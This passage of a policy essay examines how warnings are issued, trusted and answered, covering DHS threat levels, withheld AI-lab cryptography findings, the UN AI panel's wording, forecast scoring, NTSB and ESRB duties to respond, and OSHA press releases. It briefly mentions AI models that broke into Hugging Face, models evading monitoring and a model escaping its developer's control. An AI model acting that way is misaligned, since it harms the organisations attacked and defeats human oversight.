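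Officials' incentives help explain why the level never fell below yellow. They could have lost their jobs for lowering it just before an attack, but not for leaving it alone. People also suspected political motives. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, wrote in a 2009 memoir that cabinet colleagues had pressed him to raise the level days before the 2004 presidential election. He resisted, and wondered whether the pressure was about security or politics.

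In 2009 a task force appointed by the US Department of Homeland Security found that the public was at best indifferent to the department's color-coded threat system. Its replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, began in April 2011 and has no permanent threat level. Officials issue an alert only when they have credible information about a threat. They label the alert "elevated", or "imminent" if the threat is also specific and about to happen. Each alert describes the threat as precisely as officials can, explains what the authorities are doing, and recommends steps the public can take. It expires on a stated date unless officials extend it because of new information.

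Under the stricter rules, the department issued no alerts in the first four years, so nobody could tell whether people would respond to them better than to the colours. In December 2015 it added a third product, the bulletin, to describe general trends that did not justify an alert. For several years it replaced each bulletin with a new one about every six months. The bulletins were more informative than a colour, but a warning that is repeatedly renewed can come to resemble a permanent one, even if each version has an expiry date.

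### Warnings that withhold the details

Some warnings can't be specific, because the details would help an attacker. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers.

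*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing week that ended with the statement. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American secrets and breaks other countries' codes, called for the move to post-quantum encryption to be sped up immediately. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately. Many people assumed these were the ones Anthropic had published, but they were separate. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

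Outsiders could not examine the private discoveries, but they had several reasons to believe in them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a discovery, and its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA. A second government had therefore publicly supported the claim, but outsiders could not tell whether its experts had repeated the work.

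The companies' own behaviour was harder to dismiss as mere talk. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the switch of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. That commitment is expensive, and competitors and customers can check whether the companies keep it. The two companies are also rivals, and they reported finding the weaknesses separately.

Anthropic could also point to its record. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) had described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Green (2026) explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that outsiders could easily test this claim by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. He added that a subtler result from the same work, on the widely used cipher AES, was much harder to check. The December claim differed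 from both because outsiders had nothing to run or read.

Many specialists gave the NSA's word less weight. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that much of the cryptography community views the agency as a malicious actor, yet it was the most useful source of technical information that week. Under the theory of cheap talk, its warning deserved some extra credit, because an agency that reads other people's messages normally gains little by urging them to use stronger encryption. A suspicious reader might reply that the NSA could be steering everyone toward algorithms it can secretly break. But the agency, which had previously advised against hybrid methods, also allowed one that combines an older algorithm with a new one, so that an attacker would generally have to break both.

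People still guessed at the names the NSA had withheld. The agency had told operators to look for certain algorithms in their systems, including all but two of the elliptic curves, a widely used family of encryption methods. Within hours, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that the common 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency had already preferred the larger curves in earlier guidance and the list might have looked much the same without any new attack. Neither could settle the question from the public wording. If Valsorda was right, hostile experts could draw the same conclusion, and withholding the names protected less than it seemed to.

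Less expert audiences had even less information. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told the public "Do not ignore this" after receiving a briefing, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. He advised people to assume that both main kinds of web encryption were affected. Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*. The missing details left what Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls an information vacuum, which people filled with fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

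Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell almost 14% on December 3 before recovering part of the loss, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). Investors were also worried about interest rates that day, so the warning may not explain the whole fall. Some people took precautions. Tsai cites a report that 50 bitcoins were moved to more secure addresses from each of four wallets untouched since the currency's first year. By Saturday a US official was telling Caputo and colleagues that "people don't need to hoard food".

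Part of the trouble was that a warning meant for one audience reached another. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the NSA was addressing the operators of national security systems, some of whose information must stay secret for 75 years or more. An adversary can record their messages now and decrypt them decades later. Few people need to keep their shopping history secret for that long. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, presented Wednesday's two announcements as a disagreement between the government and the NSA, though the agency had signed both. Valsorda's simpler reading is that the reassurance was for the general public, and that the attack might already work but cost too much for most attackers.

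The authorities could probably have avoided much of this without revealing anything dangerous. A single announcement on Wednesday could have explained who needed to act, how soon, what was unaffected and why the details were missing. Anthropic and OpenAI covered most of those points three days later, but gave no date for revealing more.

Independent cryptographers could also have examined the work in confidence and publicly confirmed it. Soghoian understands that the people who knew had promised secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. Mathematicians can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that somebody has a result without revealing it. This does not guarantee a calm reception. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google's attempt to keep a quantum computing breakthrough secret backfired. A simpler step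 is to publish a digital fingerprint of a sealed report. Once the report is released, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody altered it before release, but until then the fingerprint proves nothing about whether the report is right.

### Is the UN panel's neutral language neutral?

People may also distrust a warning because of how it describes the danger. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the UN panel's preliminary report for defining AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". In 2019 the OECD defined AI as pursuing "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU kept a reference to design in the AI Act, but the UN panel mentions neither objectives nor designers.

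Salvaggio argues that this attempt at neutrality is political because it draws attention away from the companies that decide what to build, and that governments around the world will borrow the panel's language. Salvaggio also criticises the outlook of Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, and calls warnings of existential risk free advertising for an industry that likes people to think its products are powerful.

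The panel justified its wording by arguing that learning from data unites modern AI systems more than any one technical design does, so a definition tied to a particular design would soon be out of date. Defining a technology also doesn't settle who is responsible for it. In another passage of the report, which Salvaggio praises, the panel attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". And some dangers are hard to describe without discussing what the systems do. For example, no outside attacker directed the models that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, although people had chosen the tests and the safeguards.

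The criticism is most useful as advice on how to write warnings. If a panel reports that "AI systems may evade monitoring", nobody in particular has to do anything. The panel could direct the same finding at developers, without prescribing any policy, by reporting that they are training models in a way that makes them harder to monitor.

The argument that AI warnings are advertising applies better to companies than to the panel, which has no product to sell. A company that profits from a reputation for powerful models has a reason to exaggerate what they can do, so listeners should discount its warnings unless it also gives up something valuable. The argument can't show whether any particular warning is true, though. Bengio has a role in the UN panel, the EU panel and the International AI Safety Report, so any agreement among the three is less independent than it looks.

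### Building a record that others can check

The most direct way to hold an oversight body accountable for its warnings is to score their accuracy. Under the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950, the penalty for a forecast is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A body that gives a 70% chance of harm receives a penalty of 0.09 if the harm occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't.

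Under this score, a body minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes the chance of harm is 20% and reports 20%, its expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. Reporting 60% to get attention doubles the expected penalty to 0.32. Understating the danger to avoid embarrassment also raises it. A body that cared about its long-run score would therefore have a reason to resist both pressures in the models of reputation.

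Pedersen's famine forecasting system shows how such a record might work. Each weekly forecast carries a time stamp and a unique identifier, and after 90 days the system compares it with the official famine classification, which Pedersen does not control. The results go into a public file whose history would reveal any later edits. Pedersen also announced in advance which measures to publish and how much data each would need, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. The Brier score requires at least 100 forecasts, and the share of top-level alerts that were right requires at least 30 alerts. The design was worth copying even though the system had no results yet from forecasts made in advance when Pedersen described it in March 2026.

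A forecast score needs a simple baseline for comparison. Pedersen uses the assumption that conditions will stay as they are, which is often hard to beat. An AI oversight body could compare its forecasts with the assumption that next year will have as many serious incidents as this year.

When people heed a warning, they may prevent the harm it predicted, which makes a good forecast score badly. AI oversight bodies can partly avoid this problem by also forecasting things that their warnings are unlikely to change. An institute might give the probability that a second laboratory will reproduce its test result, or that another company's model will show the same ability within six months. These forecasts would give the institute a track record years before any catastrophe could test its larger claims.

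Publishing a record may do more to convince specialists than the public. Lim and colleagues could calculate county false alarm ratios because Iowa State University keeps a public database that compares tornado warnings with what happened. Yet residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Most people will probably never look up an AI institute's record either, but journalists, ministers' advisers and companies' lawyers can, and they often decide whether others hear the warning.

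Even a sound correction does little good unless it reaches the people who heard the original claim. On December 3 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets the US government's civilian encryption standards, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian notes that the institute posted the statement late in the day and didn't link to it from its home page or news pages. A warning body could instead keep every version of a warning on one page, with the date and reason for each change. That would also make revisions look routine, which should weaken the incentive to defend an old mistake.

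Declaring interests helps people decide how much to discount a warning, and secrecy about them leads people to assume the worst, as WHO learned with its swine flu committee in 2009. But disclosure can backfire. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and their listeners did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. It is safer to bar people with a large stake in the outcome from drafting the warning.

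Finally, a body has to say when a danger has passed. On Guadeloupe in 1976, officials took months to end an evacuation after the main evidence for it had been discredited. To guard against such delays, WHO's regulations set the temporary recommendations that accompany an emergency to expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Extensions can still go on for years. The COVID-19 emergency lasted from January 2020 to May 2023, though WHO had to review it every few months and did announce that it was over.

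Some AI dangers won't end as clearly, because a model that anyone can download stays available. The body can still withdraw particular advice once it has served its purpose. After the December announcements, for example, the NSA could state which systems no longer needed urgent attention once their operators had replaced the weak encryption. People who had done the work would then know it was finished, and the old warning would not distract them from the next urgent one.

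## Requiring the recipient to answer

A recipient can believe a warning and still do nothing, partly because it rarely has to explain why. A duty to respond leaves the decision with the recipient but legally obliges it to act on the warning or explain within a set time why not.

A complete duty to answer has five parts. The warning goes to a named addressee, so no department can assume another is dealing with it. A deadline limits how long the addressee can put off deciding. The addressee must act or give reasons. Even bad reasons are useful, because a regulator that calls a precaution too expensive has made a claim about cost that others can check. The reply must be published so that they can check it. Finally, the body that issued the warning judges the reply, since a promise to keep the matter under review can meet the deadline without reducing the danger.

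### The transport board's 82%

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot make anyone follow its safety recommendations, but since 1975 the law has required an answer to some of them. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to tell the board whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The secretary must give a timetable for whatever the department adopts and reasons for whatever it refuses, and the board publishes the replies. For recommendations about airlines, the secretary also reports to Congress every year on refusals and unfinished work. The board sends recommendations to manufacturers, airlines and state governments too, but this law does not oblige them to answer.

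The board then classifies each recommendation as open or closed, and usually as acceptable or unacceptable. It also accepts alternatives that solve the same problem, according to the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*. It matters who does the classifying, because the department and the board had been classifying the same recommendations differently. Congress's auditors urged the department to change its criteria to stop this (GAO, 1978).

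By September 30, 2025, the board had issued 15,682 recommendations and closed 82% of them as acceptable, according to the NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*. That rate is impressive for a body that can't compel anyone, but it can hardly change from year to year. In the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), it stays between 80.5% and 82.5% for 21 years, and the tiny annual changes suggest that it is cumulative. If recipients had refused all 131 recommendations the board issued in 2025, a cumulative rate would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

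The rate also doesn't measure how long recipients took to act. In News21's *Travel Safety Recommendations Ignored for Years*, student journalists and the Center for Public Integrity calculated that the average time to carry out a recommendation rose from 3.4 years to 5.4 between 2000 and 2010. Aviation took nearly four years and the highway agencies almost eight. These averages understate the delay because they exclude the quarter of recommendations that were still pending or that the board had replaced or given up on.

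Recipients accept expensive recommendations much less readily. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, examined 1,396 recommendations that the board had sent to the FAA since 2000. The board had either closed nearly a quarter of them after judging the FAA's response unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash. Of the 187 still open, it considered the FAA's response unacceptable in about a third. One of these, from 2016, would require flight data recorders on all charter and commuter aircraft. The board has repeated it five times, after accidents that killed at least 19 people. After the 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, which killed 50, the board made 25 recommendations to the FAA and eventually closed ten because of unacceptable responses, its chair told Congress (Homendy 2026).

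The 90-day limit applies only to the first reply. Since 2008 the board has wanted aircraft to carry equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. The Air Current reports that when the board recommended it for charter and commuter flights in 2021, the FAA agreed that such systems help safety but preferred to encourage their use, because a new rule could take several years. The board called this insufficient in 2022, and the FAA's next step took almost a year and a half. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. *Aviation Safety* (1996), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, had already found that the FAA generally agreed with recommendations but was slow to carry them out, and called for target dates in the FAA's first replies.

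An acceptable closure doesn't prove that the recommendation caused the change. In 2022 a missing lock ring let part of a seaplane's tail controls come apart, and the plane crashed off Washington State, killing all ten people aboard. The manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual, and the board closed three recommendations as a result. But the manufacturer had other reasons to fix the manual, including the risk of lawsuits. American Airlines has fitted more than 300 aircraft with the traffic equipment, although no rule requires it. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the board's 18 years of advocacy influenced that decision.

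### Fifty years of train control

The board's most famous success shows how uninformative a recommendation's status can be. In 1969 two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration, the railway regulator, to "study the feasibility" of automatic control at places where passenger trains have to pass each other. The regulator commissioned research and replied in 1972 that such a system was too expensive for the time being. Schanoes's *Congratulations, NTSB!* reports that the board then marked the recommendation "Closed–Acceptable Action". The label was accurate because the regulator had done the study, but no train had become safer.

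Positive train control, the technology that eventually came into use, automatically stops a train before a collision or a derailment caused by speed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, the board put automatic train control on its first list of most wanted improvements in 1990. In 1997, after a fatal crash in Maryland, it asked the regulator to require such a system wherever commuter and intercity passenger trains run. The regulator declined the following year, saying that the equipment was expensive, that it would do little unless freight railways bought it too, and that the cost might force cuts in service that pushed passengers into less safe forms of transport. In 2004 the regulator told Congress that the costs still exceeded the direct safety benefits.

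On September 12, 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A law requiring positive train control took effect 34 days later. Installation took 12 years and cost roughly $15 billion (Fortune, 2023), and Congress extended the deadline twice. By the time the National Transportation Safety Board closed its last key recommendations on positive train control in January 2021, it had investigated 154 accidents that the system could have prevented (NTSB, 2021).

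The board had identified the remedy, but 38 years of recommendations had not produced a law. Congress was already considering a bill, partly because of a 2005 collision in which leaking chlorine killed nine people, and it passed the bill sooner because of the Chatsworth crash. The board may have kept Congress from choosing a weaker remedy, but Congress might not have chosen any remedy for years if the Chatsworth crash had not happened.

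The regulator's refusal wasn't obviously wrong, either. According to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), the preventable accidents had killed almost 300 people in 50 years, or about six a year. If the $15 billion system lasts 20 years and prevents all such deaths, it will cost around $125 million per life saved, roughly ten times what the Department of Transportation normally considers worth paying. This estimate leaves out injuries, damage and the possibility of a toxic leak in a city. Even so, under the cost-loss rule, a recipient can sometimes be right to refuse a sound warning.

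### Act or explain

Article 17 of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)'s founding regulation imposes a duty of this kind. Recipients of a recommendation must tell the board and the EU's main institutions what they have done in response, and justify any inaction. Each recommendation sets its own timetable. Dierick notes that this "act or explain" rule applies to recommendations but not to warnings, so a government that receives only a warning doesn't have to answer.

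In housing, the board has followed warnings with recommendations. In 2016 it warned eight countries about house prices and household debt. In 2019 it sent recommendations to six of them and warnings to five other countries. It assessed all eleven again in 2021, and The Unassuming Economist (2022) reproduces the results.

| Received in 2019 | Risk still high in 2021 | Risk medium in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
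| A recommendation, with a duty to act or explain | Denmark, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden | Belgium, Finland |
| A warning, with no duty to answer | Norway | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland |

The table can't show whether a duty to answer helped. Countries with the duty look worse mainly because the board chose them for recommendations after earlier warnings had not resolved its concerns. Even without the duty, the Czech Republic tightened its mortgage rules after receiving a warning, according to ESRB (2022). Germany also received a warning but did not do enough to satisfy the board, which then issued a recommendation.

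Formal compliance is high. A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation* (2024) reports that the board judged every recipient fully or largely compliant with one recommendation, about the extra capital that banks should hold in good times. Dierick attributes such results partly to the board's membership, which includes the heads of national central banks. Many recipients therefore help to write the recommendations they later receive, which makes them more willing to comply and perhaps less willing to ask for anything painful.

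A recipient can also comply without fully addressing the risk. In February 2024 the board still rated housing policies in the Netherlands and Sweden as only partly appropriate and partly sufficient, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB publishes follow up report on vulnerability in the residential real estate* (2024). That was more than seven years after it first warned both countries.

Where countries did act, the board may not have been the reason. In 2019 it recommended that Luxembourg create a legal basis for limits on mortgage lending. Luxembourg passed such a law that December, but its government had proposed one before the recommendation, as Delano noted at the time. And higher interest rates were the main reason housing markets cooled after 2022.

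Follow-up can take years. For a 2019 recommendation about sharing information on foreign banks' branches, the board moved the deadline for replies from the end of 2023 to June 2025, and published its assessment in ESRB (2026). In that time, an AI model could become several generations out of date.

### The Climate Change Committee

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 created a committee of experts, now called the Climate Change Committee, to advise on cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate. It reports to Parliament on the government's progress by June 30 each year, and the government must answer its points by October 15. The committee also recommends carbon budgets, five-year legal limits on national emissions. Ministers who propose a different limit must publish their reasons.

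Governments have answered the annual reports, and Parliament set each of the first six carbon budgets at the level the committee recommended. Britain also met the first three, but the 2008 recession and the pandemic both reduced emissions, and power companies were closing coal plants for several reasons. The committee also knows roughly what ministers will accept, and may have taken that into account when recommending the budgets.

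Ministers have been less receptive when the advice would stop something they want. In 2023 the committee advised against expanding any airport until the government had a way to manage capacity across the country. The government did not adopt that advice, and in January 2025 the chancellor backed a third runway at Heathrow.

The same committee has had much less success on preparing for floods and heat, although the government must answer those reports too. In 2023 its adaptation chair called the previous ten years a "lost decade". One likely reason is that the law sets no adaptation target comparable to a carbon budget, so a minister can answer every point without committing to a measurable result. Courts can also enforce carbon budgets. The High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting them did not satisfy the Act. The court was applying the Act, not the committee's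 advice, but campaigners could not have won either case if ministers had only been obliged to reply.

### Coroners' reports

Coroners in England and Wales investigate sudden and unexplained deaths. If an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must report it to whoever may have the power to reduce that risk. This duty comes from the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, and recipients have 56 days to reply, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. They must describe what they have done or plan to do, or explain why they propose no action. The Chief Coroner publishes most reports and replies.

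The coroner identifies the danger but does not prescribe a solution, as DAC Beachcroft's *Future Death Reports 2026* (2026) explains, and then has no further role. Nobody is responsible for judging whether the reply is adequate or whether the recipient keeps its promises. The Chief Coroner, quoted in Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026), defends this on the grounds that "coroners are judges, not regulators".

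Estimates of how many recipients reply differ widely. Coroners issue several hundred reports a year, and the Chief Coroner counted only 16 from 2024 that still lacked at least one reply. But InquestIQ's *Recipient Scorecards*, an unofficial count of published replies, lists replies from the health department to 60% of 803 reports and from the prison service to 78% of 166. Briefly's *Coroners' advice on maternal deaths in England and Wales routinely ignored* describes a study in which nearly two thirds of 29 reports about maternal deaths between 2013 and 2023 had no published reply. Some recipients probably answered the coroner privately, and the unofficial figures cover many older reports. Still, hospitals can learn from each other's replies only if they are published.

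Since January 2025 the Chief Coroner has named organisations that don't reply to Prevention of Future Death reports. The lists come out every six months, and the latest is Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026). The law firm TLT criticises the system for relying on goodwill and reputation, and fears it could become "a procedural formality".

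Nobody knows how many deaths the reports prevent. An inquest may take place a year or more after the death, and by then the hospital has usually investigated and may have changed its procedures. If it has, its reply to the coroner describes improvements that the report did not cause.

### What the AI Office owes the panel

The AI Office's two-week limit for deciding on a qualified alert is shorter than any of these deadlines, but the other parts of a duty to respond are mostly missing.

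| Warning | Deadline | Reasons for refusing | Reply published | Who judges the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport board's recommendation | 90 days, for the Secretary of Transportation | Required | Yes | The board |
| Systemic Risk Board's recommendation | Set in each recommendation | Required | Mainly through the board's assessments | The board |
| Climate Change Committee's annual report | October 15 | An answer to each point | Yes | The committee, in later reports |
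| Coroner's report | 56 days | Required | Usually | Nobody |
| Qualified alert | Two weeks once complete | No express duty | No express duty | Nobody |

The gap looks unintentional, since the European Commission's regulation entitles even a national authority to reasons if the AI Office refuses its request to borrow the panel's experts. The panel could argue that EU institutions have a general duty to give reasons for their decisions, but it is unclear whether closing an alert counts as such a decision.

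The Commission could fix this by copying one sentence from elsewhere in its own regulation. Two weeks is short for a full technical answer, so the office could give brief reasons by the deadline and a fuller account within, say, 90 days. It could publish the reply later, with trade secrets removed. The panel would also need the right to say publicly when it finds a reply inadequate, which its members' confidentiality rules might now prevent.

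### Does the warning fail when it matters most?

Critics of warning-only bodies can still object that recipients adopt inexpensive recommendations and refuse the rest. The American record partly supports them. The FAA adopts most recommendations, but it has resisted many that would impose large costs on an industry. Congress acted on train control only after 25 people died at Chatsworth, passing a law 34 days later. A law passed after an equivalent AI disaster would be no use if the disaster were irreversible.

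The most expensive recommendations are not always the most important, though, as the figures on train control suggest. The critics have a stronger case on aircraft icing. News21 counted more than 710 deaths in icing-related crashes over the 30 years that the FAA spent considering the board's recommendations. Some of those people would have died even if the FAA had acted sooner, but at about 24 deaths a year, this delay probably led to far more deaths than the one over train control.

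In all these cases, somebody had the power to act. The FAA and the railway regulator could write binding rules, but they hesitated because of cost, lobbying and slow procedures. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told Featherston and colleagues that the agency's rules must pass a cost-benefit analysis, while the board can recommend whatever it thinks would prevent a crash. If Congress let the board write rules, it would presumably require the same analysis for them. The country might then have a second cautious regulator and no independent source of warnings.

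AI differs because there is often no regulator. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single independent AI body, established in law. The body would set codes of practice and transparency requirements, monitor harms and impose sanctions. According to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026), the committee objected that developers deal with the AI Security Institute voluntarily and that no regulator can test a model before release or block one that poses unacceptable risks. A duty to respond wouldn't fill that gap, because a minister who agreed with the institute would still have no power to stop a model's release.

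*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, March 2026) argues that binding international rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis, and that countries respond better when institutions and draft agreements are already in place. It recommends that governments give AI institutes formal roles in responding to a crisis, "not just advisory or risk-monitoring roles". It also recommends that governments prepare contingency powers that take effect automatically when specified events occur. These could include powers to demand data quickly and to restrict an AI system's operation temporarily, subject to transparency and oversight by the courts.

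### The case for keeping the two apart

A body that both approves models and warns about them may have to warn about its own mistakes. An AI regulator that had cleared a model in March would find it embarrassing to call the same model dangerous in June, a problem a separate institute would not have. Congress faced a version of this problem with the transport board. The board began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, whose agencies regulate much of what the board investigates. In 1974 Congress separated the board from the department and authorised it to evaluate how well those agencies do their work.

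Enforcement powers could also make a body more cautious in its warnings. If an institute could fine a company, its warning might become evidence in its own case. Its lawyers would want to read every draft, and would probably ask for proof where the scientists had only a strong suspicion. Companies would be more guarded too, for fear that what they disclosed would be used against them. American law reduces that fear by barring lawyers from using the transport board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. NASA's confidential reporting system depends on a similar separation from the FAA, the aviation regulator.

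This argument is weaker for AI than for aviation. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA gives it information nobody else could, but an AI company that withholds a model from a voluntary institute leaves it with nothing to examine. Parliament could require companies to submit models and still leave any penalties to another body. The transport board can already demand evidence but cannot act on it. Much of what the human rights committee wants is therefore compatible with an independent warning body, and the two conflict only if the people who write the warnings also decide the sanctions.

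### Warnings that start a review

A middle course is to have a warning automatically start a review by a different body that has the power to act. British consumer law has worked this way since 2002. Certain consumer groups, which can't fine anyone themselves, can make a "super-complaint" about a market that harms customers. The competition authority must publish a reasoned response within 90 days, and it can open an investigation that can lead to binding orders.

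In September 2005 the charity Citizens Advice used this power against payment protection insurance, which lenders were selling to many borrowers who could never claim on it. The Office of Fair Trading opened a study that December and referred the market to the Competition Commission in 2007. In 2009 the commission decided to ban lenders from selling the insurance along with the loan, but a legal challenge followed and the ban took effect in 2012. The super-complaint guaranteed only that the process would start promptly. The financial regulator was already examining these sales, so Citizens Advice was not solely responsible for the outcome.

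An AI version would need temporary measures, since a model can spread around the world in less than a day. But the more a warning triggers automatically, the stronger the evidence for it has to be. Suppose a dangerous release would cause a loss of 100, a review costs 1 and a pause during the review costs 10. By the cost-loss rule, a warning that triggers only a review is worthwhile above a 1% chance of harm, while one that also imposes a pause costs 11 and needs a chance above 11%. If every warning caused a pause, the panel couldn't justify issuing one for a 5% chance of harm, even though that chance is high enough to justify a review.

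Starting a review and ordering a pause therefore need separate rules. A third of the EU panel can already ask the AI Office to obtain a company's documents, and the same share could be enough to start a review. A pause might require either a majority of the panel or an event of a kind governments had defined in advance, as Chatham House proposes, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The company could challenge the pause in court, and the pause would end on a fixed date unless the reviewer renewed it.

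The reviewing body could still let a case stall, as the FAA did after its first reply on collision equipment. American law partly addresses this problem by requiring the Secretary of Transportation to explain missed deadlines to Congress in an annual report on airline recommendations. If the AI Office had to give the European Parliament a similar explanation for every alert still open after six months, it would have to justify delays to people who can question its officials and help set its budget.

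## When publicity alone changes conduct

Most warnings don't require a reply, but the company or government being warned may still change course because other people read the warning too. A treadmill maker can ignore a press release from a safety agency more easily than it can ignore thousands of customers who want their money back. The effect of publicity therefore depends on whether any of these readers can do something the company or government wants to avoid.

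### Who can make inaction expensive

| Who reads the warning | What they can do | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Stop buying or using the product | A named product and an alternative to it |
| Investors | Sell shares or pay less for new ones | A reason to expect lower profits |
| Insurers | Raise premiums or refuse cover | An estimate of likely claims |
| Courts | Award damages | An injured person, and usually proof that the company should have known |
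| Staff | Quit or bargain for safer practices | Another job, or enough strength to bargain |
| Voters | Remove a government | Somebody to hold responsible, and an election |
| Rival firms | Win customers with a safer product | A comparison that buyers trust and care about |

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) cites research showing that BP's margins and sales volumes fell significantly in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill. Drivers knew the brand and could usually fill up somewhere else. A hospital that has built an AI model into its records system can't switch so quickly, and it can't learn what to avoid from a warning about "advanced AI" in general.

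Investors react to harm only if they expect it to reduce profits. If a model's failures would mostly hurt strangers, the company's shares may not fall until a lawsuit or a new law looks likely. Insurers can charge the company for the same risk through yearly premiums, but an insurer that can't estimate a risk may refuse to cover it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the policyholder to bear the loss, but it removes the insurer's reason to check how careful the policyholder is.

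A public warning can matter in court years later, because a company that received it will struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. It can affect staff much sooner. In a 1984 study that Johnson cites, workers who learned about the hazards of their jobs wanted higher pay and were more likely to quit. AI researchers can easily find other work, though often only at a company with the same problem. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, said when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 that both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

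### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best measurement of how publicity affects companies comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not publicize the cutoff, so employers had no reason to aim just below it.

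*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) separates the effect of publicity from the effect of being a bad employer by comparing penalties of similar size. A plant with a $41,000 penalty is probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first was likely to get a press release. Johnson looked at what inspectors later found at other workplaces nearby.

In the 2017 working paper, workplaces within five kilometres of a penalised employer and in the same industry had 0.45 fewer violations per later inspection if that employer's penalty was above the cutoff for a press release. But crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, because the offices followed the rule loosely. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations. That is a 73% drop from the average of 2.36 near employers just below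 the cutoff. Serious accidents also fell, but workplaces in other industries did not improve.

*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that an ordinary OSHA inspection leads to 48% fewer later violations at the same workplace. The published study estimates that one press release has the same total effect as 210 inspections, while the working paper's estimate was at least 40. The working paper counted only the group within five kilometres, where OSHA carried out about 20 inspections on average. The larger figure probably covers a wider area, since Johnson's 2022 slides, *Regulation by Shaming*, show improvements up to 50 kilometres away.

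Employers improved only where unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that a press release gives workers an argument, but they need bargaining power to use it. He also found evidence that managers weren't simply afraid that OSHA would inspect them next. That fear should have led them to fix the violations described in the press release, but they reduced other violations at least as much.

OSHA had penalised the employers on both sides of the cutoff, and every press release announced a penalty, so the study measures what publicity adds to a fine, not the effect of a warning from a body without powers. Johnson also cites a 2005 study of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which found that inspections ending in a fine reduced violations across the state, while inspections without one had no detectable effect elsewhere. A warning-only body that expected one press release to have the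 same effect as 210 inspections would be assuming that the fine made no difference.

### Peloton's eighteen days

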